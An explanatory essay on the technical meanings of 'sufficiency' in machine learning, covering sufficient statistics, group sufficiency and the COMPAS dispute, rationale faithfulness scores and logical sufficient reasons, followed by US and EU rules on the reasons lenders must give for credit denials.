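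A common objection to checklists is that authors can tick every box without doing better research, and a tidy checklist may make a weak study look sound. An example from Kapoor and colleagues supports this. In 1,792 biomedical papers, authors had promised to share their data on request, which looks good on a form, but they did not provide the data for 1,669 of the papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a false answer on one of their info sheets could reassure reviewers who have no code to check it against, but they reply that a precise claim is at least easier to challenge than a missing one. That seems right, provided someone has the time and skill to challenge it. Checking can be slow even when authors cooperate. Editors of a special issue of the journal *Socius* spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers from the authors' code and data, and succeeded with seven.

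*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) lists the length of the STARD-AI checklist as a possible barrier to its use, along with the risk that new kinds of AI will make it out of date. If a journal or agency can enforce only a few items, access to the code and data should probably be one of them. Researchers found the leakage in the civil war papers because the code and data had been published.

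## What machine learning means by sufficiency

Machine learning papers often call something "sufficient" without meaning that anyone had enough evidence for a decision. The word has at least four technical meanings, and a vendor could truthfully use any of them in front of a regulator who has the ordinary meaning in mind. (The test for "sufficient context", which asks whether a system's documents contain an answer, is closer to the ordinary one.)

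### Sufficient statistics

The oldest meaning comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who introduced it in the 1920s. Suppose an agency checks n fraud flags, each with the same unknown probability p of being right, and the results are independent. If k flags turn out to be right, the probability of that exact sequence of results is

pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The formula does not depend on the order of the results, so an auditor who wants to estimate p can discard the list and keep only k and n. For example, if 6 of 8 flags were right, there are 28 possible orders, all equally likely whatever p is, so the auditor would learn nothing more about p from knowing the order.

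A summary of data is a sufficient statistic for an unknown quantity if it keeps all the information in the data about that quantity. More exactly, once you know the summary, the probabilities of the remaining details no longer depend on the quantity. Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the assumptions of the model. If the agency replaced its program halfway through the checks, p may have changed, and the order of the results would then matter.

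A statistic can be sufficient even when it comes from far too little data. For example, "8 out of 8" is sufficient for p, the probability that a check succeeds, but it contains only the information about p that eight checks provide.

### Group sufficiency

Fairness researchers apply a similar idea to scores. A score has group sufficiency if, once you know someone's score, their group gives no further information about the outcome. For two groups and every score s, this means

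P(positive outcome | score s, group 1) = P(positive outcome | score s, group 2).

Under group sufficiency, if 60% of men with a risk score of seven reoffend, then 60% of women with a seven must reoffend too. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this condition calibration, but it is weaker than calibration in the usual sense, which requires the predicted risk to match the actual rate. If a program predicts a 90% risk for a set of men and women, and 60% of each group reoffend, the prediction is far too high but still meets group sufficiency.

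Group sufficiency conflicts with another natural requirement, that a system should make errors at the same rate in each group. Suppose that a program labels people as high or low risk. Its precision is the share of high-risk labels that are right, and group sufficiency requires the same precision in both groups. Let p be a group's base rate and let the program miss a share m of those who reoffend. It then correctly labels p × (1 − m) of the group as high risk. Each correct label comes with (1 − precision) / precision false ones, and these fall on the 1 − p who do not reoffend. So

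false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − m).

If precision and m are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too. The table shows two groups of 600 people, each with a precision of 60% and 35% of reoffenders missed.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Do not reoffend | 420 − 120 = 300 | 420 |
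| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 195 | 117 |
| Reoffenders missed | 105 | 63 |
| Others labelled high risk | 130 | 78 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

People in the first group who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label as those in the second. The program could lower the first group's false positive rate to 19%, but only by missing 72% of that group's reoffenders or by raising its precision for that group to 78%. With that higher precision, a high-risk label would no longer indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

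The example only partly meets group sufficiency, which also requires people with low-risk labels to reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Here, the rates are 38% in the first group and 16% in the second. If both were 25%, with precision still at 60%, the false positive rates would be 57% and 8%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They require a score to be calibrated within each group. They also require people who turn out positive to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who turn out negative. Call these averages y and x. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals the base rate p, so

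(1 − p)x + py = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

If the base rates differ, the same x and y can satisfy this in both groups only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the score predicts every outcome perfectly. All three conditions can therefore hold only with perfect prediction or equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much.

### The dispute over COMPAS

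This conflict became public in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the program that scored Eric Loomis, was biased against Black defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of people assessed before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then searched public records for new arrests within two years. They counted scores of five to ten as higher risk.

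| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica also reported that Borden, who is Black, had a high score but no new charges two years later, while Prater, who is white, had a low score and was serving an eight-year sentence for a later break-in. This proves little, because any imperfect score will produce pairs like this. The second and third rows of the table are much better evidence.

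Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, responded by citing the last row, which shows that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias. Chouldechova says they verified that COMPAS has group sufficiency for race, at least approximately. But she shows that a program with equal precision must have unequal error rates if one group is rearrested more often, so both sides could be right about their own figures. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff too low, but a large gap remained at a higher cutoff.

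In ProPublica's data, 35% of Black defendants with low scores had a new arrest, compared with 29% of white defendants with low scores. If each label had corresponded to the same rate of new arrests in both groups, at the overall rates of 61% for higher-risk labels and 31% for low ones, the groups' different base rates would have led to false positive rates of about 53% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. Perfect group sufficiency at this cutoff would therefore have widened the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica objected to.

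Neither side's figures are entirely reliable. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected precision but barely changed the false positive rates. The data also record arrests rather than crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a score could have group sufficiency for arrests and still exaggerate how often Black defendants offend.

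Group sufficiency matters to a judge, who needs to know what a score means for the defendant in court. A defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. If every higher-risk label added two years to a sentence, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about five months longer, on average, than white defendants with no new arrest.

Still, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason is that the rate, like overall accuracy, depends on who else is in the group. If police charged many more white people with trivial offences, and most of them got low scores and did not reoffend, the rate for white defendants would fall. Unequal error rates are better treated as a reason to investigate, and to ask whether a high score should lead to a penalty at all, than as proof that the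 score is biased.

A program can also satisfy group sufficiency for race but not for sex. ProPublica found that 61% of men with scores of eight or more reoffended, compared with 48% of women with those scores. A judge who read men's and women's scores the same way would overestimate the women's risk. Correcting this would probably mean taking sex into account, which Loomis objected to.

Lenders have a more basic problem, because outside mortgages they are mostly not allowed to ask about an applicant's race. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) reports that US courts generally expected plaintiffs to compare approval rates among qualified applicants, which is closer to comparing error rates than to testing group sufficiency. Courts took this approach largely in claims of unintentional discrimination. A 2026 rule has since removed the "effects test"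 for such claims from the main US regulation on equal credit (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

### The sufficiency score of a rationale

Sufficiency can also describe an explanation. A rationale is a part of the input, such as two sentences from a claimant's file, that supposedly led a model to its answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for testing whether it really did. Both start from the probability that the model gives its answer on the full input:

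- **Sufficiency** is that probability minus the probability the model gives the same answer when it sees only the rationale.
- **Comprehensiveness** is that probability minus the probability the model gives the same answer when it sees everything except the rationale.

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability of fraud on a whole file, 85% on two selected sentences alone and 30% on the file without them. Sufficiency is the drop from 90% to 85%, or 0.05, and comprehensiveness is the drop from 90% to 30%, or 0.60. A low sufficiency score is good because the two sentences alone produce nearly the same probability as the whole file. Some researchers reverse the sign so that higher is better, so readers have to check which version a paper uses.

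A sentence can score well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness. If a file mentions a hidden job twice, either sentence may be enough for the model, so each has excellent sufficiency. But deleting one changes nothing while the other remains, so each has a comprehensiveness of about zero. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which tests models that explain themselves in a different language from the text, therefore considers the two scores together. When sufficiency improves but comprehensiveness falls, it concludes that the model is selecting a kind of summary rather than the evidence it relied on.

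DeYoung and colleagues called how to measure faithfulness an open question, and it still is. One difficulty is that a file with most of its words removed is unlike anything the model saw in training, which alone may make the model behave strangely. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) calculates sufficiency for words that people had highlighted in six collections of text, using four models. In one example, a model was more confident that a film review was positive when it saw only "the greatest family-oriented" than when it saw the whole passage. The paper concludes that the score mainly captures the effect of the surrounding text, and that a good score does not predict that the highlighted words will help a model classify correctly. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows that developers can greatly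 improve a model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary inputs. An auditor should therefore not accept these scores from a vendor without testing the model independently.

Even an accurate sufficiency score measures whether a rationale is enough for the model, which may be far from enough for a person. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used two methods to extract rationales for its predictions. The first method scored 0.61 for sufficiency, where higher is better, compared with 0.25 for words chosen at random.

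A legal expert then read the extracted passages from ten cases without seeing the rest of the documents. In seven cases, the first method's passages did not support a violation and were not enough to establish one. The second method's passages failed both tests in nine cases. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based". Another expert's selections contained fewer words in total than the first method's and were far more sufficient. The study was small, with ten cases and one assessor, but a difference of opinion does not easily explain the failures. The fragments may well have been faithful, in which case the model was predicting violations from text that no lawyer would accept as grounds.

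### Sufficient reasons in logic

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes a model's output whatever the other inputs are. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any value would break this guarantee. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses the term for models with yes-or-no inputs. Other papers call the same thing an abductive explanation.

Suppose a lender approves an application if (A and B) or C, where A is a steady job, B is a deposit and C is a guarantor. An applicant with only a deposit is turned down. The sufficient reason is the absence of A and C:

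- Without a steady job, she cannot satisfy "A and B".
- Without a guarantor, she cannot satisfy C.
- Her deposit makes no difference, since the lender would turn her down with or without it.

Neither the lack of a job nor the lack of a guarantor is enough alone to guarantee her rejection. She could still be approved without a job if she had a guarantor, or without a guarantor if she had a job and a deposit.

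A decision can have several sufficient reasons. In an example from *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), a college rejects an applicant. One sufficient reason is that the applicant failed both the essay and the interview. Another is that the applicant failed the interview and had a low test score and middling grades. Both reasons include the failed interview, so passing it would have changed the result, but a better essay alone would not. According to *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020), the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially, which makes it impractical to list them all for a large model.

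The guarantee is also so strict that, for a complex model, a sufficient reason may include nearly every input. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes a looser, probabilistic version. A set of values is a δ-sufficient reason if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when the other inputs vary as they do in some population. Suppose half of all applicants have A, half have B and half have C, independently. An applicant without a guarantor then has a 75% chance of denial, so the missing guarantor alone is a sufficient reason at δ = 0.75.

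This version depends on the population. If 90% of applicants had a steady job and 90% had a deposit, only 19% of those without a guarantor would be denied. Adding a true fact can also weaken a reason. In the original population, an applicant with no guarantor has a 75% chance of denial, but a 50% chance if she also has a deposit.

Computing these reasons can be very slow. Finding the sufficient reason with the fewest values is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, so no known method is fast in every case, and it is harder still for neural networks. Programs usually start with every input instead and drop one at a time, as long as they can prove that the output will stay the same. In the college example, this could produce the three-part reason and miss the two-part one.

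For decision trees, this shortcut is fast in the strict version. In the probabilistic version, even finding a set from which nothing can be removed is NP-hard, partly because adding facts can weaken a reason. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that exact answers take much less computation for simple models in which each input contributes separately to the score. It also defines sufficiency only for changes within a chosen distance of the original input, so its guarantee does not cover an applicant whose income turns out to be twice what the file recorded.

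### Whether any of these shows that the evidence was enough

A sufficient statistic at least concerns how much information a summary keeps, even if the data behind it are thin. Group sufficiency, rationale scores and sufficient reasons are further from the legal question, and a short argument shows that none of them can establish that a decision had enough evidence:

1. A property can establish this only if no decision with plainly too little evidence has it.
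2. Decisions with plainly too little evidence can have group sufficiency, excellent rationale scores and sufficient reasons.
3. So none of these properties can establish that a decision had enough evidence.

The simplest example of group sufficiency is again a program that gives everyone the base rate as their score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this meets all three of their conditions if both groups have the same base rate. The program does so without using anything in anyone's file. If the base rates differ, as they often do, a program can give everyone their own group's rate, such as 50% in one group and 30% in the other. The score already reveals the group, so knowing the group adds nothing. This program has perfect group sufficiency even though it decides entirely on bare statistical evidence.

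Group sufficiency is a reason to use the same threshold for everyone. Without it, a score that justifies a phone call or a penalty in one group may not justify it in another, as ProPublica's figures for men and women suggest. Group sufficiency is therefore useful evidence about the system, provided that the recorded outcomes are accurate.

A program might give a 90% probability of fraud whenever a file contains an email, and 5% otherwise. The email would score almost perfectly as a rationale, with a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.85, even if it were only about a change of address. These rationale scores would still help an auditor discover that the program relies on emails. An agency can also take a poor score as a sign that its stated reasons may not describe what the program did, although Shanklin and colleagues show that different measures of faithfulness can disagree.

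Darwiche and Hirth prove that every decision has at least one sufficient reason, a minimal set of input values that guarantees the output. All the inputs together fix the output, so one can start with the full set and remove values until removing any more would allow the output to change. If the model always gives the same output, the sufficient reason is the empty set. The proof does not depend on how the model was built, so even the decisions of a neural network with random weights have sufficient reasons. For example, having two phone numbers and a birthday in March might be enough to guarantee that such a network denies an applicant, whatever the other inputs are.

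The first premise rules out proof that a decision was well supported, but not weaker evidence, since a property could still be more common among well-supported decisions than among others. Group sufficiency may offer a little evidence of this kind. Every decision has a sufficient reason, so the existence of one doesn't change the odds that the decision was well supported.

A sufficient reason from a well-tested model differs from one given by a random model, but the tests provide the system evidence, and someone still has to check that the facts in the file are true. The phrase "whatever the other inputs are" covers only the inputs that the model has, although it can make a file sound complete.

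Sufficient reasons are more useful for deciding what to check. The lender in the example can ignore the deposit and confirm that the applicant has no steady job and no guarantor, since an error about either would reverse the denial. An applicant who knows the reason can check the same two facts.

Sufficient reasons can also reveal bias in a system even when the decision being explained is unbiased. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college admits Susan, who passed the entrance exam, has high grades and comes from a rich town. The exam and the grades are one sufficient reason, and the exam and the town are another. Because the exam and grades are enough, she would have been admitted wherever she lived, so the decision to admit her is unbiased. But the second reason proves that the college's program would treat some other applicant differently because of their hometown.

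## The reasons a lender must give

A US lender that turns down an applicant must be able to tell her why. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces. They make no exception for software, so a lender owes an applicant the same explanation whether a neural network or a loan officer rejected her.

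### What the notice must contain

The duty applies to adverse action, which includes refusing a loan, refusing a customer's request for a higher credit limit, and making some unfavourable changes to an existing account. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to send an adverse action notice. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

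The reasons a lender gives must be the principal reasons for its decision. The lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation calls such statements "insufficient", meaning that they give the applicant too little information, not that the lender had too little evidence.

The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any principal reason. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then rejects her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

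The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must name the factor even when its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, and the commentary's example is "age of automobile". An applicant given this reason learns that the age of her car counted against her, but not whether people with old cars are worse at repaying loans.

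Many lenders also use a credit score from another company. A separate law requires them to disclose that score and up to four key factors behind it (five if one is the number of recent inquiries). Those factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy Regulation B.

### Two approved ways of choosing the reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable methods, both suited to a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

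In this invented example, the pass mark is 100 and the applicant scored 65.

| Factor | Applicant | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 37 | 30 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 20 | 28 |

The applicant's largest shortfalls relative to people who just passed are in payment history (15 points) and existing debt (12). Relative to all applicants, they are in length of employment (18) and payment history (10). A notice listing either pair of reasons would comply, but the first might lead her to pay off debt and the second to stay in her job. The first comparison seems more useful to her because she needs to reach the pass mark rather than resemble the average applicant.

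Lenders may use any other method that produces substantially similar results. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) says it is unclear whether firms use either of the two methods in the commentary.

### A true account of a decision with poor grounds

A lender can follow all these rules and still have poor grounds for its decision. Suppose it rejects people who list two phone numbers, without checking whether they default more often. A notice reading "number of phone numbers" would be specific and accurate. If the lender instead wrote "insufficient income", it would break the rules, even if the applicant's income was too low for the loan. The notice rules govern the stated reasons and leave the case evidence and the system evidence almost entirely to the lender.

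The reasons must also accurately state what the lender based its decision on, even if that information was inaccurate. If an applicant's file wrongly lists an unpaid debt and the lender relied on it, "delinquent credit obligations" is the right reason to give. The notice is then valuable because it lets her see the mistake and dispute it.

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) finds two purposes in the history of these rules. One is to help applicants correct errors and improve their credit. The other is to discourage discrimination, as the Senate reasoned in 1976 that lenders would discriminate less if they knew they had to explain their decisions.

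The same pressure can improve a lender's grounds more generally. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer of one lender who said that developers choosing variables have to ask themselves, "[a]re you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" That question would probably deter a lender from using phone numbers. It protects much less against a factor that sounds respectable but predicts nothing. Other analysts doubt that the notices help consumers much, because people can rarely act on them.

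### Applications with missing information

Regulation B does address whether evidence is sufficient when an application is incomplete. If the lender "lacks sufficient data for a credit decision" and the applicant could supply the missing information, the lender can either deny the application, giving incompleteness as the reason, or ask her in writing for the information. The letter must specify what is missing, set a reasonable deadline and warn her that the lender will not consider the application further if she doesn't reply.

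A lender can decide on an incomplete application if it has enough data to do so. But if it then denies the application, it must give its actual reasons, and "incomplete application" can't be one of them.

This is a much better way to treat silence than Michigan's system, in which an unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud. A credit applicant who ignores a proper request may have to apply again, but the lender makes no finding against her.

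The weakness is that the lender decides how much information is enough. Under the CFPB's definitions, an application is complete once the lender has everything it regularly obtains and considers for that type of credit. The lender must be reasonably diligent in collecting this information, for example by ordering a credit report promptly. But a lender that regularly considers only an address and an income could treat an application as complete with just those two items.

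Software can also hide the fact that data are missing. Some models fill in a missing value with a typical one and produce a score, so nobody at the lender asks whether the data were sufficient. Other models count a missing value against the applicant. The missing value may then be the true reason for a denial, but the lender is not allowed to call the application incomplete if it had enough data to decide. It is probably safest to name the particular missing item, much as the CFPB's sample notice does with "unable to verify credit references".

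### "Demonstrably and statistically sound" systems

Another part of Regulation B concerns system evidence. To count as an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system, a system must meet four conditions:

- Its data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable recent period.
- Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
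- Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender periodically revalidates it and adjusts it when necessary to keep it predictive.

A lender may buy a system built from other lenders' data, but must validate the system on its own data once it has enough. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* suggests two ways to check a system already in use. The lender can calculate the delinquency rate in each band of scores, which is close to a test of calibration. It can also check whether recent applicants resemble the ones in the validation data, which could reveal that an old test no longer applies. There is no fixed schedule for these checks and no minimum accuracy. The delinquency rates leave out rejected applicants.

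These conditions would be sensible for any model that decides on loans, but a lender has to meet them only if it wants to use age as a predictive factor. Even then, the system may not count age against an applicant who is 62 or older. Any system that doesn't meet the conditions is a "judgmental system", the legal category that also covers a loan officer's personal assessment. The lender can still use it, with tighter limits on how it considers age. An unvalidated neural network could therefore be lawful under this part of the regulation, as a judgmental system.

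Banks have faced broader expectations from their supervisors. O'Shaughnessy describes Federal Reserve guidance, known as SR 11-7, which recommended that banks document and validate their models, monitor them in use, and give independent staff enough influence to challenge them. The guidance was not binding, and it mainly concerned the risks that bad models pose to banks. A bank whose model wrongly rejects many good applicants may lose some business without being in danger.

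### Dividing a denial among its causes

A scorecard has separate points for each factor, so finding the largest shortfall is easy. In a machine learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. One common solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from a game among players who had earned them together. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, adapted a version of it to loan denials:

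1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Put the factors in some order. Starting with the reference applicant, change one factor at a time to the rejected applicant's value, and record how much the predicted risk rises or falls at each step.
3. Do the same for every possible order.
4. Average the changes for each factor. This average is the factor's share of the difference in risk between the two applicants.

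The shares always add up to the whole difference, and the lender names the factors with the largest shares. Nair and colleagues prefer to measure risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

With 20 factors, the full calculation requires scoring about a million combinations of the two applicants' values. If the model combines factors only in pairs, 760 evaluations are enough.

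For a linear scorecard, the order makes no difference. If the reference applicant has the average values of people who just passed, the Shapley shares match the shortfalls in the commentary's first method. But when factors interact, they no longer have separate scores to compare, so it is hard to say whether a Shapley ranking is "substantially similar" to either approved method.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which the ranking leaves out what the applicant most needs to know. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Past missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. When the factors are added one at a time, whichever of the first two comes later is credited with the full 4 and the other with nothing. Averaged over both orders, short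 history and credit use get 2 each, so both rank below missed payments and inquiries.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the omitted factors would reduce the risk more than correcting either of the named ones. Suppose this applicant's risk of default is 82% and the lender rejects anyone above 10%. Correcting the missed payments would lower her risk to 18%, so she would still be rejected. If her credit use was recorded wrongly, correcting it would lower her risk to 8% and she would get the loan, but the notice gives her no reason to check it.

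The notice is still of some use to her, since correcting both named factors would lower the log-odds by 5.5. Ranking factors by what each correction would do alone would not clearly be better. That ranking would name the short history and the credit use, but correcting both removes the same 4 only once. Neither ranking gives the most helpful pair, which is the missed payments plus either the short history or the credit use. Correcting that pair would lower the log-odds by 7.

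Shanklin and colleagues also describe a case that favours the Shapley method. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so a ranking by individual corrections would give both factors zero and might omit the main cause of the denial. The Shapley method would split the penalty between them. (A sufficient reason in the logical sense avoids dividing effects into shares, but it can be too long for a notice.)

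They conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies what the notice claims about the model. "Principal reasons" could mean the factors with the largest shares of the risk, or the ones whose correction would help most. The regulation doesn't specify which, so a lender can't defend its method just by saying that the Shapley shares are mathematically correct.

The choice of reference applicant also affects which factor counts most. Suppose each year less in a job adds 0.1 to the log-odds, and each extra ten percentage points of credit use adds 0.3. An applicant has been in her job for one year and uses 80% of her available credit. Her employment contributes more than her credit use (1.9 against 1.8) if she is compared with someone who has 20 years in a job and uses 20%, but less (0.3 against 0.9) if she is compared with someone who has four years and uses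 50%.

Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly choose a reference with values at or near the maximum. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice is supposed to explain why this applicant did not qualify. Their argument seems right, and it fits the commentary's comparison with people who barely passed. Nair and colleagues see difficulties in using the nearest point on the threshold, because the threshold's location is itself estimated from data and a different reference for each applicant could be hard to explain to customers.

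### Assumptions behind a short list of reasons

An accurate list of reasons can still be poor advice. Barocas and colleagues compare principal reasons with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different result, such as an extra $5,000 of income. They identify four assumptions that people make when they expect either kind of explanation to be useful:

- **A change in a factor corresponds to something the applicant can do.** If she raises her income by taking a new job, her length of employment goes back to zero, and she may still not qualify. If she waits for a raise, both factors improve.
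- **The lender can put different factors on one scale using only its own data.** One lender's data might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000. They could then give the same person different reasons.
- **The factors matter only for this decision.** An applicant who wants to change jobs for better health insurance would be unwise to stay just to improve her length of employment.
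- **The model is stable, always responds to a factor in the same direction, and gives only a yes or a no.** Lenders retrain their models, and a model could favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. An applicant may also want a loan only at a low interest rate, which could require different changes from those that would get her an expensive one.

Only some of these assumptions affect whether a notice is true. The choice of scale does, because it can change which factors the lender names. The difference between a raise and a new job matters only if the applicant treats the notice as advice. The fourth assumption shows a weakness in the commentary, which lets lenders leave out the direction of an effect. If a model prefers people with two to four years in a job, an applicant given the reason "length of employment" may not know whether she has been there too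 briefly or too long.

A notice that gives the best advice may explain the decision less well. A counterfactual identifies what is easiest to change, so it could hide the fact that the decision depended mostly on something the applicant can't change, such as her race. Principal reasons are better at exposing this, which is a good argument for keeping them in a law against discrimination.

Lenders could offer several explanations, or a tool for trying out different values, and let applicants choose what is useful to them. But Barocas and colleagues expect lenders to resist, because enough answers would reveal the model. As long as the list of reasons is short, the lender has considerable power over what the applicant learns.

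### US law after the changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2022 the CFPB issued a circular, a statement of how it interpreted the law, about complex algorithms. As O'Shaughnessy recounts, the CFPB warned lenders that they could not excuse a failure to give reasons by arguing that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". It added in a footnote that explanations based on approximate models might not be accurate enough. This cast doubt on methods that fit a simple model around one applicant and explain that model instead of the lender's. The Wells Fargo method avoids this problem because it uses the scores of the lender's own model. In a second circular, in September 2023, the CFPB told lenders not to tick a reason on its sample form unless it reflected the actual reason for the decision.

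The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with much of its other guidance. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official commentary on notices did not change. A lender that uses a complex model still has to describe accurately the factors it scored. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's explicit warning about approximations, which leaves more room to argue over how close an approximation has to be.

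The CFPB made a larger change on April 22, 2026, when it issued a rule removing the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to the rule's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*. Under that test, a lending practice with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless the lender could justify the practice. The rule left the notice requirements in place.

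The effects test sometimes required lenders to justify their reasons for rejecting applicants. If rejecting people with old cars mainly excluded one racial group, the lender could have to show a legitimate business reason for considering a car's age, even if its notices were accurate. The revised Regulation B no longer requires this, although other laws may. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and accurate notices can help expose it, but they are much less useful against a neutral-looking factor that the lender openly names.

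Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on July 21, and the parties will file arguments until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Lenders must follow the revised rule unless a court sets it aside.

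A separate CFPB rule of May 1, 2026 removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans. This will make it harder for outsiders to find patterns in those reasons.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It also entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Barocas and colleagues recount a long debate among lawyers over whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only of the system. An official body of data protection regulators concluded that it meant at least an explanation of the individual decision.

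The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on two cases about credit scores. In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the applicant might not get an explanation from anyone, since the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

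Regulation B deals with this gap by requiring the lender to give reasons for its own decision, even if it bought the score. Passing on the agency's list of key factors doesn't satisfy that duty.

In the second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claimed the information was a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

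The court also suggested that an agency could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, so it depends on the same assumptions. In the example with four factors, the applicant could learn from such an explanation that correcting her credit use would get her the loan, which she could not learn from the notice based on Shapley shares. But an agency might describe only a few convenient changes and leave out a factor that had counted heavily against her, whereas Regulation B forbids a lender to omit a principal reason.

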